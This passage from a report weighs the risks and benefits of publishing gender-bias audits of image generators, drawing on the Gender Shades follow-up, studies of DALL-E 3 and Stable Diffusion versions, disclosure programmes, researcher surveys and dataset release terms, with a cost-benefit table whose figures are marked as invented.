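In this formula, m is the number of manipulators that publication adds, k is the number of pictures each one skews, w is the extra weight given to deliberate skew, r is the share of unintended skew that a fix removes, and S is the number of unintentionally skewed pictures. With the numbers above, the break-even point Δp* is 20,000/500,000, or 4 percentage points. If publishing raises the chance of a fix by less than 4 points, silence is better. For someone who gives deliberate and accidental skew equal weight, the break-even point falls to 0.4 points.

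Adding two of the alternatives changes the comparison. Suppose a private report raises the chance of a fix by 3 percentage points and causes no misuse. Suppose also that publishing the results but sending the word list only to the company works as well as full publication, and adds 8 manipulators instead of 20.

| Option (all figures invented) | Expected reduction in skewed pictures | Added misuse, weighted | Balance |
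|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full publication | 25,000 | 20,000 | +5,000 |
| Private report only | 15,000 | 0 | +15,000 |
| Results public, word list private | 25,000 | 8,000 | +17,000 |

In the table, full publication does better than silence but worse than either a private report or publishing the results without the word list, so comparing it only with silence can mislead. However, the table leaves out users who read the audit and correct their own pictures. If they correct 10,000 a year, or 1% of the skewed pictures, full publication does as well as the private report, and publishing the results without the word list increases its lead. The table also leaves out the value of letting other researchers check the list for mistakes.

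If people run the generator on their own computers and only a fifth of the pictures come from updated copies, a fix removes 10% of the skew instead of 50%. The break-even point for full publication then rises from 4 to 20 percentage points.

One large manipulator could outweigh all the small ones. If a supplier of prompts used the audit to skew 100,000 pictures, the weighted harm would be 1,000,000, twice the benefit of a certain fix. But if there were a 90% chance that the supplier would have found the wordings anyway, the audit would add only 0.1 manipulators in expectation, and disclosure would break even at 20 points.

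Whether to publish an audit also depends on the reference distribution. If the generator already matches it, there is no unintended skew to correct, so publication can only add misuse.

Most of these quantities are hard to observe, especially the number of additional manipulators. How publication affects the chance of a fix is easier to study, because outsiders can test a company's product before and after an audit appears.

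## Before-and-after studies: does publishing an audit reduce bias?

The best-known before-and-after study tested face-analysis software. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial products, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (which sells Face++), labelled politicians in photographs as male or female. They reported in *Gender Shades* (2018) that all three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether the products had improved, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

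### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru used a form of coordinated disclosure, telling the companies before the public. On 19 December 2017, they sent the companies a version of the paper without company names. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the paper, with the names, at a conference two weeks later. They did not release the photographs before the repeat test, but their paper gave enough detail for a company to recreate the set of photographs and tune its product to it.

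IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. The dates suggest that these counts start from the private notice. If so, all three releases came after the newspaper story, which appeared 52 days after the notice. That could just be because retraining takes time. The companies also had reason to expect publication, so nobody knows whether they would have acted on a private report alone.

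All three products had improved by August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already low, hardly changed. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

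| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | no figure | 6.6% | no figure | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | no figure | 8.7% | no figure | 31.4 points |

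### The missing baseline

To measure the effect of the audit, researchers would need to know how much the products would have improved without it. A common method uses companies outside the audit as a comparison:

effect = (change at the named companies) − (change at the other companies)

Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much, if at all, they had improved by 2018. They may have made no progress, or they may have improved a lot from a worse starting point.

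The published figures put a rough limit on that second possibility. If Amazon had also cut its errors on darker-skinned women by 30.4 points, its error rate in 2017 would have been about 62%, compared with about 35% for the worst product in the original audit. That is hard to believe, so Amazon probably improved less than the most improved of the named companies. If Amazon and Kairos had each improved by 17.7 points, the smallest drop among the three named companies, they would have started at 49% and 40%. Those rates are also high, but harder to rule out.

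IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is more direct evidence of its effect. But five companies are a small sample, and Kairos was not a clean comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to the audit. Buolamwini had also led the audit whose effect the follow-up measured. Publication probably sped up the corrections, but by an unknown amount.

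IBM's own test is a good reason to let outsiders check a correction. The company built a version of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

The improvement was also specific to gender labeling. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A company that had fixed its gender labels could still have this disparity in face matching.

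One attempted remedy caused harm of its own. To get more varied faces, IBM built a dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to their photographs being used in face recognition.

Publishing the audit also let campaigners outside the named companies cite it, which they could not have done with a private report. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and civil rights groups made similar demands of other firms. During the protests over racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. It is unclear how much the audit contributed to these decisions, because many other things were happening that month.

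### Why generators are a harder case

When software labels a woman politician "male", everyone, including the company that sells it, can agree that it made a mistake. Correcting those mistakes also lowered the products' overall error rates, so the companies had a commercial reason to do it.

The prompt "a photo of an engineer" has no correct gender, so a company could lose customers or a government contract whichever gender ratio it chooses as a reference. Newspapers could rank Microsoft, IBM and Face++ by their error rates, but a company that makes a generator can usually find some measure on which it does well. The pressure that worked on face analysis companies is therefore likely to be weaker on companies that make generators.

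### Has correction concentrated on English?

Most audits of generators use English prompts. If companies mainly correct what auditors measure, English output should be more balanced than output in other languages. Saeed and colleagues suspect that this has happened. Their evidence is that the feminine nouns they tested had a significant effect in 12 of 15 comparisons with Chinese, but in only seven of 15 with English. About three quarters of those nouns are occupations or positions of power, which they describe as the main targets of bias correction in English.

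Averaging the results for each generator gives some support to the idea that generators have a special correction for English. For the feminine nouns, which have male stereotypes, DALL-E 3 drew men 51% of the time in English and 81% in Chinese. The figures were 68% and 83% for Ideogram, and 78% and 76% for Flux. DALL-E 3 was also fairly balanced in English on the masculine nouns, which have female stereotypes, drawing men 40% of the time compared with about 14% for the other two. If such a correction exists, DALL-E 3 has the strongest one and Flux has none. This fits OpenAI's public account of tuning DALL-E 3 to show more diverse people.

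However, OpenAI made that change in the prompt-rewriting step, which, according to Klassert and colleagues, also translates German prompts into English. A correction at that point should reach every language, unless the rewriting model handles non-English prompts differently. Comparing the rewritten prompts for the same noun in English and Chinese would help show whether it does. Training data that shows more men alongside Chinese captions could also produce the gap.

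Saeed and colleagues' explanation is unproven, and even if it is right, the companies might have corrected their English output without any published audit. OpenAI, for instance, tuned DALL-E 3 after its own early trial.

### One person and two people

Most audits ask for a picture of one person. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL-E 3 for two, with prompts like "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". They used 20 occupations with male stereotypes and 20 with female ones, paired them in every combination and order, and had human annotators judge the apparent gender of each person. Their score is

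S = 100 × (people who match the stereotype − people who don't) / all people

so 100 means that everyone matches the stereotype and 0 means that half do.

DALL-E 3 had an overall bias score of 10 for pictures of one person and 47 for pictures of two. Wan and Chang conclude that the model looks almost unbiased in the usual single-person test, but that its bias appears when a prompt puts two roles side by side.

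The score of 10 makes DALL-E 3 look less biased than it was, because it averages 50 for the female-stereotyped occupations and −30 for the male-stereotyped ones. A score of 50 means that about 75% of the people drawn were women, and a score of −30 means that only about 35% were men. DALL-E 3 was therefore drawing mostly women for both kinds of job. With two people in the picture, the share of men in male-stereotyped jobs rose to about 75%, while the share of women in female-stereotyped jobs stayed almost the same.

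This fits the idea that companies fix only what auditors test, much as better gender labels did not guarantee fair face matching. But Wan and Chang did not test an earlier version of DALL-E, so they have no "before" measurement for pictures of one person or of two. The contrast between two roles may also bring out a stereotype that a correction aimed at pictures of one person was too weak to remove.

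They also found that a simple remedy can overcorrect. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either role, regardless of gender, cut the score for the ten most stereotyped occupations from 92 to 26. But for pairs like an accounting manager and an accounting assistant, it turned a score of 19 into −11, a mild bias in the opposite direction. In a second method, which worked better, a language model looked at several of the pictures, described any bias it found, and gave the generator new instructions. One round brought the occupation score down from 47 to 2.

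Other researchers disagree about whether DALL-E corrected the bias at all in images of one person. In a small study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E favoured women, and they suggest this was because OpenAI changed prompts behind the scenes. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. For occupations with balanced workforces in Finland, women made up 3.2% of the people in DALL-E 3's images and 48.4% of those in Ideogram's. Even for occupations where women hold over 90% of the jobs, fewer than half of DALL-E 3's images showed a woman.

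The three studies used different prompts, and OpenAI may have changed the service between them. Wan and Chang also had only three single-person pictures for each occupation. But the studies' results differ too much to say with confidence that DALL-E 3 had solved even the problem auditors tested most.

### Audits of successive versions

A better way to look for progress is to run the same test on several versions of one generator, as *Newer Is Not Fairer* did with Stable Diffusion. Whether its results count as progress depends on the reference:

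| Version | Share of men | Average distance from an equal split | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Of the four versions, the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, comes closest to the gender balance of the actual workforce, but it is no closer to an equal split than the oldest. It drew many more women in traditionally female jobs. Men made up 45% of its teachers, for instance, down from 76–83% in earlier versions. But all of its programmers, firefighters and construction workers were men.

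The newest version also helps only the people who use it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* describes a "deployment gap", in which SDXL remained one of the most widely used versions although it was the most biased of the four. People who use a generator adapted for a particular purpose may also miss the improvement. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared 103 models from the sharing site Hugging Face and found that bias fell slightly from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 3.5 but was higher in models made for art and animation. Its measure combines skewed output with other faults, such as omitting things named in the prompt, so it is only a rough guide to gender bias.

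Companies with closed products might respond more to criticism, but there is less evidence to compare. *Newer Is Not Fairer* includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. The model drew men in 80% of its pictures of programmers and 70% of its pictures of firefighters, compared with at least 94% for every version of Stable Diffusion. All its construction workers were men. The test used only 20 pictures per occupation and included no earlier OpenAI model, so it can't show whether the company had improved.

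These audits also can't show whether publication caused a change. A new version of Stable Diffusion has different training data and a different design, and its makers may not have read any audit.

Researchers could get closer to an answer with an experiment. They could test a generator on 100 occupations in several languages, publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the occupations, and test all of them again a year later. If bias fell more in the published half, publication would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in both halves, the result would be harder to interpret, because the company might have used the published results to reduce bias across all occupations, or it might have been working on the problem anyway. However, users would have to wait a year for half of the findings.

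### Where an auditor can report bias

Longpre and colleagues cite research that found outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' fixes to ordinary software. But software companies have had decades to build channels for such reports, and some pay a bounty for each flaw. AI companies have copied this system mainly for security flaws.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI risks. Harmful output was in scope in 45% of cases, compared with 91% for breaches of ordinary security goals. The 45% presumably counts only policies that took a position on harmful output. They give no separate overall figure for bias. They also found that most publicly recorded incidents involved unsafe content, while companies and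 academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

Large developers' reward programmes offer little to someone with a gender audit. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, and attacks on accounts or the platform, but does not list bias. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition would be hard to meet for a skew towards male engineers, because people disagree about the right share of men and a change for one occupation may not work for others.

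Google's AI reward programme excludes content-related issues, according to SecurityWeek, though the company encourages researchers to report them in other ways. Bias is probably a content-related issue. Anthropic's disclosure form, one of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, covers only vulnerabilities. An auditor can still write to these companies or use a general feedback form, but is unlikely to be paid and may not get an answer.

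Longpre and colleagues mention two bounties for finding bias, one from Twitter for the algorithm that cropped users' pictures and another from the group QueerInAI. They also describe an event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 where participants submitted statistically valid reports of flaws in AI models and an independent panel settled disputes. That format suits gender-bias audits, because an auditor has to show a pattern across many pictures and the company may dispute the reference used for comparison.

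*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a way to pass each report to every affected company. The FLARE-AI tool puts the first and third proposals into practice. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet harmed anyone, and a basic report needs only six answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design. But the companies still decide whether to act on the reports, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to faster fixes.

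A formal programme isn't essential. Buolamwini and Gebru got results by sending the companies a paper and then publishing it with their names.

### Legal protection for auditors

In the United States, auditors who use a product in ways its maker doesn't allow may breach the company's terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced this risk by using the three face-analysis products as a paying developer would, without trying to access their inner workings.

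Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules of a disclosure programme. Piao and colleagues describe safe harbour as protection for security researchers. If a programme excludes bias, an auditor can't safely assume that the promise covers a bias audit.

Public law gives researchers only a little protection. Longpre and colleagues cite exemptions in US copyright law that give limited permission for research on protected systems, and EU and OECD initiatives that favour immunity for researchers who work within an authorised disclosure scheme. They call safe harbours for good-faith researchers essential and warn that a reporting tool like theirs doesn't settle questions of liability.

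Auditors face less risk when they test generators that anyone can download. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested Stable Diffusion on a single consumer graphics card, without needing an account that a company could close, though a model's licence can still set conditions. Auditors therefore need legal protection most when they test closed services.

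## Surveys and ethics statements: how researchers treat misuse

The law affects whether an auditor can safely test a generator, but the auditor still has to decide whether the results are safe to publish. Two surveys and a large collection of ethics statements give some idea of how carefully researchers make that decision. They cover language technology as a whole, the field in which Friedrich and colleagues published MAGBIG, rather than just gender audits.

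### What researchers say they do

Kaffee and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey from April to June 2022 and advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 finished. The researchers discarded the other responses, most of which stopped after the opening questions about participants' backgrounds.

Of the 48, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to limit misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing and 22.7% said they chose tasks that they believed were hard to misuse. Others wrote ethics statements, described the limits of their work or restricted access to it. (Neither 31.8% nor 22.7% is a whole number of people out of 48. Both would fit a total of 44, so the researchers may have calculated them from the written answers they could classify.)

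Respondents mostly considered misuse while developing an idea or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Choosing a safe topic is of limited use to an auditor, who doesn't yet know how large the effect is or which words cause it. Kaffee and colleagues also point out that harms are often easier to identify once the research has produced something.

The respondents rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale where 5 meant very vulnerable. Work on ethics averaged 4.1, second only to applications at 4.3. Machine translation and multilingual work averaged 3.3, and resources and evaluation 3.1. A multilingual gender audit could belong to any of the last three areas. But an average could be based on as few as three answers, and the published scores don't show whether anyone was thinking of bias audits.

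Respondents listed "ethics washing", where a company uses ethics research to look more responsible than it is, among the harms of such research. A company could misuse an audit this way without manipulating any prompts, by advertising a good score on a narrow test as proof that its generator is fair. DALL-E 3's apparent balance in pictures that show only one person is an example of such a score.

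The survey's percentages are weak evidence about the whole field. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey, and only four respondents were based outside Europe and North America. The share who consider dual use important would fall from 77% to 14% if everyone who dropped out thought it was unimportant, and rise to 96% if they all thought it was important. The likely direction of the error matters more than these extremes. A third of respondents do nothing to prevent misuse, and the share is probably higher among researchers who were less interested in the subject and didn't complete the survey.

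### Applying the checklist to an audit

Kaffee and colleagues used the survey to write a checklist of eight questions, which they want conferences to add to their existing ethics forms. For an audit of prompt language, the answers might be:

| Question (shortened) | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Did you state the intended use of what you created? | Yes, to measure and correct bias |
| Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Hardly |
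| Could it have a military application? | Hardly |
| Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group? | Yes, by leaving women out of pictures |
| Could someone use it to manipulate people? | Yes, by hiding a deliberate skew in ordinary wording |
| Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | Depends on the researchers |
| Did your institution train you about misuse? | Depends on the institution |
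| Did an ethics board review it for dual use and approve it? | Probably not |

The two clear warnings, about harm to a group and about manipulation, are correct but not very informative. The same answers would apply to a method for planting a backdoor in a generator, which is far more useful to an attacker than a list of French nouns. The checklist covers whether misuse is possible, but not how much publication would add to what a manipulator can already do, or whether withholding part of the work would help.

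Kaffee and colleagues left ethics washing off the checklist because it applies only to some areas of research. That makes sense for a general checklist, but an auditor who relies on it could overlook one of the more plausible misuses of an audit.

They present the checklist as a starting point for discussion, and it would work reasonably well as one. It is short, and answering its question about harm to groups would at least make an auditor think about misuse. Two more questions would make it more useful for audits: what could someone do with this publication that they couldn't do before, and which parts do other researchers need in order to check the result?

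### Researchers who work on text generation

In October 2024, van Miltenburg surveyed a special interest group on language generation after the executive board of its parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), asked about dual use. About 5% of the group's mailing list replied (23 of 400 to 500 members). The main questions were open-ended, and van Miltenburg grouped the reported problems without counting how many people raised each one. The results show which problems some researchers have thought of, but not how common any opinion is.

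The respondents were concerned about deliberate abuses such as scams, impersonation and disinformation. They also raised bias, as something that could spread if people relied too heavily on generated text. No respondent is reported to have suggested that a user might skew the output on purpose, though people answering a short open question can't be expected to list everything.

One suggested safeguard was to release as much as possible as open source, so that others could assess the work critically. Some of the people Kaffee and colleagues surveyed instead limited access to prevent misuse. Open release makes an audit's mistakes easier to find, but it also makes the audit easier to copy. Respondents who say only that they take precautions may therefore mean incompatible things.

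Seven of the 23 thought that some topics were ethically or legally out of bounds. Their examples included military applications and persuasive text for manipulation. Van Miltenburg replied that researchers can have good reasons to study any of the topics mentioned, but should handle them with care.

Two respondents saw little point in the survey. One called the question about negative effects ridiculous, because people can misuse matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. A participant in the earlier survey wrote, "Please don't ruin science." The respondent who mentioned hammers is right that the mere possibility of misuse can't justify withholding a finding, but overlooks how much a particular publication would add to the risk.

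### What authors write in their papers

Ethics statements are better evidence than surveys in one respect, because researchers write them for actual papers. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) searched 8,048 papers from the ACL, the field's main conference, for sections with titles such as "Ethics Statement". They found 1,580 statements, 480 from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023. The share of papers with a statement rose from about 14% to 23%, though the search could have missed statements with unusual titles.

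Two of the researchers then listed the concerns in each statement and classified the statements by type. The most frequent concerns included bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact, but over a third of the statements named no concern. Most statements contained disclaimers, for example that the work raised no ethical issues, that the annotators received fair pay, or that the authors followed the ACL's code of ethics. Karamolegkou and colleagues end their own ethics statement with a disclaimer that they foresee no major risks.

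An ethics statement that names no concern isn't necessarily careless. A slightly better method for finding the verb in a sentence may have no foreseeable misuse worth discussing, and if a form requires researchers to name a concern, some will invent one. The more serious problem is that readers can't tell from a generic disclaimer how carefully the researchers considered misuse.

Naming a concern doesn't show that it affected a decision. Karamolegkou and colleagues put actions that researchers took in a separate category, which includes releasing a dataset only to people who sign an agreement. So some researchers in the field change how they release their work. Karamolegkou and colleagues don't report how often concerns about misuse lead to these changes, or how often papers that measure bias discuss misuse.

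### Four audits of prompt language

Four audits from 2025 and 2026 that tested how the language of a prompt affects generated images treat the subject very differently:

| Audit | Subject of its ethics section | Does it raise misuse? | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues, 2025 version | Binary gender labels and the reference distribution | No | Benchmark and code are public |
| Saeed and colleagues | Stereotypes, transparency and misuse | Yes | Code and dataset are public |
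| Holtermann and colleagues | The annotators' own cultural biases | No | A data statement says the prompts are for analysing bias, not for training |
| Klassert and colleagues | No ethics section | No | Code and dataset are public |

One of the four papers mentions misuse, and none reports changing its release because of it. The sample is small and not random. Even if half of all such audits changed their release over misuse, a random sample of four would still include no such audit about one time in sixteen. The papers suggest that these changes are not routine, but can't show how rare the changes are.

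Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with only two gender categories leaves some people out, but they defend using one on images of people who don't exist. They also advise MAGBIG users to consider which reference distribution suits their application, a precaution against honest mistakes but not deliberate exploitation.

The omission is odd because the same first author raised the "dual-use dilemma" in the paper on Fair Diffusion, the tool for setting gender shares. Perhaps researchers associate misuse with tools more than with findings, though not consistently. Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues discussed misuse when they published methods for creating bias.

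Leaving misuse out of the MAGBIG paper may have been reasonable, since someone who wants images of a particular gender can ask for them outright and would gain little from the benchmark. But a sentence or two explaining this would have given readers a reason to think the risk was small and shown that it had been considered.

Saeed and colleagues discuss misuse in two sentences, but they don't say who might exploit the findings or whether the word list would help them more than the general result. A reader who suspects that a supplier of prompts could exploit the list therefore has no specific claim to dispute. The sentences would fit almost any paper on bias, so they don't explain why full release was right for this one.

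Holtermann and colleagues state an intended purpose in their data statement, which answers the first question on the checklist. That helps a developer who might otherwise train a model on the prompts. It would do little to stop a manipulator, who would also want to analyse a generator's bias.

### Who should decide what is too risky to publish

Authors made all of these decisions about their own work. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked who else might make them. Their test case was a 2019 paper from a major conference that used records of Chinese court cases to predict the length of defendants' prison terms.

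They worked through a list of questions about the dataset and found several problems. Its makers had removed the defendants' first names but not their surnames, and the paper mentioned no ethical review. The worst danger came from the system's intended purpose, helping a court to sentence people, rather than from misuse.

The conference had given reviewers no basis for rejecting the paper on ethical grounds. In the next year's call for papers, it asked authors to discuss ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers that handled them badly. Leins and colleagues call this an important first step but doubt that the ACL should be an ethical gatekeeper, or has the resources to be one. They suggest that authors who release code or models could attach a structured risk assessment, with a plan for managing any risk they find.

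Authors are in the best position to assess how their findings could be misused, because they know what the experiment cost, which prompts worked and how easily someone could repeat it. But they also want the publication, so they shouldn't be the only judges. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the most favourable example of self-regulation that Leins and colleagues discuss. The company released larger versions over nine months while it studied the effects with other organisations, and found minimal evidence of misuse. Leins and colleagues commend the effort but point out that it was voluntary and that many institutions lack the resources for it. A university group that audits an image generator has no practical way to monitor misuse for nine months.

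Reviewers are more independent than authors, and they can ask for a specific answer where a paper is vague. They have less power to keep a finding secret, because researchers often post their papers online before review is complete. Reviewers also tend to specialize in the method and have no particular knowledge of how a recruiter or a prompt supplier works. They could reasonably check whether a paper describes a plausible misuse and justifies what was released, but it is unrealistic to expect them to estimate how many people would misuse an audit.

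Universities and companies could provide a more formal review, but many researchers don't have access to one suited to assessing misuse. Only 37.5% of the people surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues felt positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse. Van Miltenburg reports a concern that researchers in industry may have no ethics board. Existing boards also focus on protecting study participants.

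For a recent audit of text generators, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in four countries who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same questions to eight language models. The models' direct answers broadly matched the people's. But when the models wrote scripts and other media about someone in one of these roles, they shifted towards men, especially in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. An ethics board approved the questionnaire and the data collection. An audit of the models alone would have had no survey participants to protect, but its findings about prompt language would have been just as open to misuse.

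Kaffee and colleagues describe a proposal for boards to consider a project's effects on society when researchers submit their plans. This could work for a project to build a tool for biasing generators, because its purpose is clear from the start. It suits audits less well, because the board would have to decide before anyone knew whether the generator was biased.

Governments have occasionally decided whether research could be published. Leins and colleagues recall the case of Ron Fouchier, a virologist who found a way to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he could publish, and later granted it. Leins and colleagues note that algorithms are unlikely to be fatal and that export controls don't cover them. Government control over gender audits would raise a further problem, because governments have a stake in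 the results. Officials who object to a company's gender corrections would have a political reason to welcome some audits and suppress others.

The people a skew would affect have the strongest claim to be heard, and authors may underestimate their concern. Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people and found that ordinary users of language technology were slightly more worried about misuse than professionals were. Most participants were between 20 and 40 years old, and the researchers didn't record where they lived, so the difference may not hold for the general public.

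Affected people can't easily judge technical questions, such as whether a word list would work on next year's generator. But for most audits, comments on a draft from a few job applicants and from designers who write prompts in the language concerned would be enough outside advice. The auditors could then make the decision themselves and explain it in the paper. An auditor who plans to release a ready-made tool for finding inconspicuous biased prompts should also get an independent review before posting it, because nobody can reliably withdraw the tool afterwards.

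## Release records: how bias datasets are shared, and on what terms

Anyone who copies a word list or a folder of images can keep it after the auditor takes the original down, so auditors have to decide before publication what to post and on what terms. Some kinds of audit material help people check the result much more than they help anyone misuse it.

### What an audit can release

| Material | What it adds to checking | What it adds to misuse |
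|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Readers can spot faulty words and rerun the test | Ready-made wordings |
| Translation method | Readers can see whether a skew came from the translation | Little, because any dictionary has the masculine job titles |
| Generated images | Others can relabel them or look for other biases | Little, because a manipulator wants new pictures |
| A gender label for each image | Others can recalculate the results by word or template | A ranking of the wordings by strength |
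| Code | Readers can find mistakes in the calculation | Little, unless the code searches for skewed prompts |
| Summary results | Readers know what the auditors claim | Which generators and languages respond most |

Per-image labels can let readers run analyses that the published tables don't allow. The GRAMVIS tables combine four prompt templates, so readers can't tell how much of the shift came from the nouns and how much from words like *seine*. With a label for every image, anyone could separate the templates without generating new images.

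Anyone with the same labels could also rank the 200 nouns by how strongly each one shifts gender, which a manipulator would most like to know. An auditor worried about this could replace the nouns with code numbers. Readers could still compare the templates, but they could no longer see that *un starlette* has the wrong article.

Readers may need a dataset's files even to count its prompts. Friedrich and colleagues give MAGBIG's size as 3,630 prompts, but the sets they describe add up to 3,780. The difference of 150 equals the number of prompts with a German gender star.

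Klassert and colleagues' description of BAFIS, a dataset based on MAGBIG's prompts, has a similar gap. They list three kinds of English prompt and five kinds of German prompt, with 151 of each. That makes 1,208 prompts, but they give the total as 1,057, so one German set is missing from the count. Their pooled figures for German mean something quite different if the missing set is the feminine job titles than if it is the gender-star forms. Anyone with the prompt file can check this by counting rows.

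The translation method matters because translators make choices that affect gender. Friedrich and colleagues wanted a masculine noun for every job, but translation software tends to use feminine words for jobs like "maid". For these jobs, they generated 100 alternative translations and took the most probable one with a masculine noun. They acknowledge that this raised the risk of errors, so native speakers reviewed the prompts afterwards. The translation pipeline is public, so readers can find the words that needed this treatment and check them first.

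### Five releases compared

Four of the datasets in the next table come from the audits of prompt language by Saeed, Friedrich, Holtermann, Klassert and their colleagues. The fifth is older and comes from *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which compared DALL-E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts for 146 professions and for people of different genders and ethnicities.

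| Dataset | What the researchers released | Generators tested | Stated purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMVIS | Code and dataset, which the paper describes as 28,800 pairs of prompts and images | Three hosted | Transparency and reproducibility |
| MAGBIG | Prompts, code and translation pipeline | Five downloadable | Users should pick a reference distribution that suits their application |
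| Surface-over-Semantics | Translated prompts, annotators' labels and code | Seven downloadable | For analysing bias and not for training |
| BAFIS | Code and a dataset of 21,140 images | Hosted and downloadable | People who voted on the images accepted a CC BY licence |
| Stable Bias | Images, code and browsing tools | One hosted, two downloadable | To help others audit more generators |

None of the five papers describes an application procedure for getting the data, and none names a licence for its new dataset in the main text. Users should also check the repository, which may contain a licence, but one for the code does not automatically cover the prompts or the images. If there is no licence at all, it is safest to assume that the owner has not given permission to reuse the material. Because a company lawyer would probably take that view and someone intent on misuse would hardly care,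 a missing licence mainly deters the people the auditors hoped to help.

The Italian research institute FBK released mGeNTE, a collection of European Parliament sentences for testing gender-neutral translation, under CC BY 4.0. This licence allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit and indicates any changes. The *SISPI Benchmark*, a set of 49,664 generated pictures of people in 194 professions, is free "for research purposes". That phrase leaves some doubt about whether a company may use the pictures to test its own product, which is one of the uses an auditor should most want to allow.

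Other researchers use data from these audits. BAFIS extends MAGBIG, and *FairT2I* (2025) presents a method for correcting bias, which people evaluated on 50 professions drawn at random from the Stable Bias list. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a program that finds differences between generators and tests it on 252 profession prompts, which the paper credits to Luccioni and colleagues. The program found that the generator SD-Lightning tended to give glasses to women in office jobs but not to men.

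These examples show legitimate reuse, but they can't show how it compares with misuse, which leaves no citations.

### Why images are worth keeping

Prompts are enough to repeat an audit only while the generator stays the same. A company can change a hosted generator without notice or withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce the old results. Even during their study, Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether DALL-E 2 was altering their prompts, or whether they were using the same model on different days. In such cases the saved images are the only evidence of how the generator behaved.

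Images from downloadable generators are easier to recreate. Holtermann and colleagues used one fixed random seed for their main set of images, so anyone with the same model files, software and prompts should be able to recreate them closely. Their repository lists no images, but this is a small loss. Releasing the images matters more for GRAMVIS, the DALL-E 3 and Midjourney parts of BAFIS, and the DALL-E 2 part of Stable Bias.

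Saved images also make checking cheaper. Of the $1,980 that Saeed and colleagues spent on GRAMVIS, $1,780 went to generating images, at about six cents each, and $200 covered classification and some early tests. A researcher who doubted the gender labels could relabel the saved images for at most about a tenth of the full study's cost.

The images are worth relabeling. Saeed and colleagues checked 500 of them and report at least "93% agreement when all models agreed" and almost 100% when two did. Unanimous labels ought to be at least as accurate as majority ones, so these figures may show only how often the three classifiers agreed with one another, not whether their labels were right. Human raters could settle this in an afternoon if they had the images.

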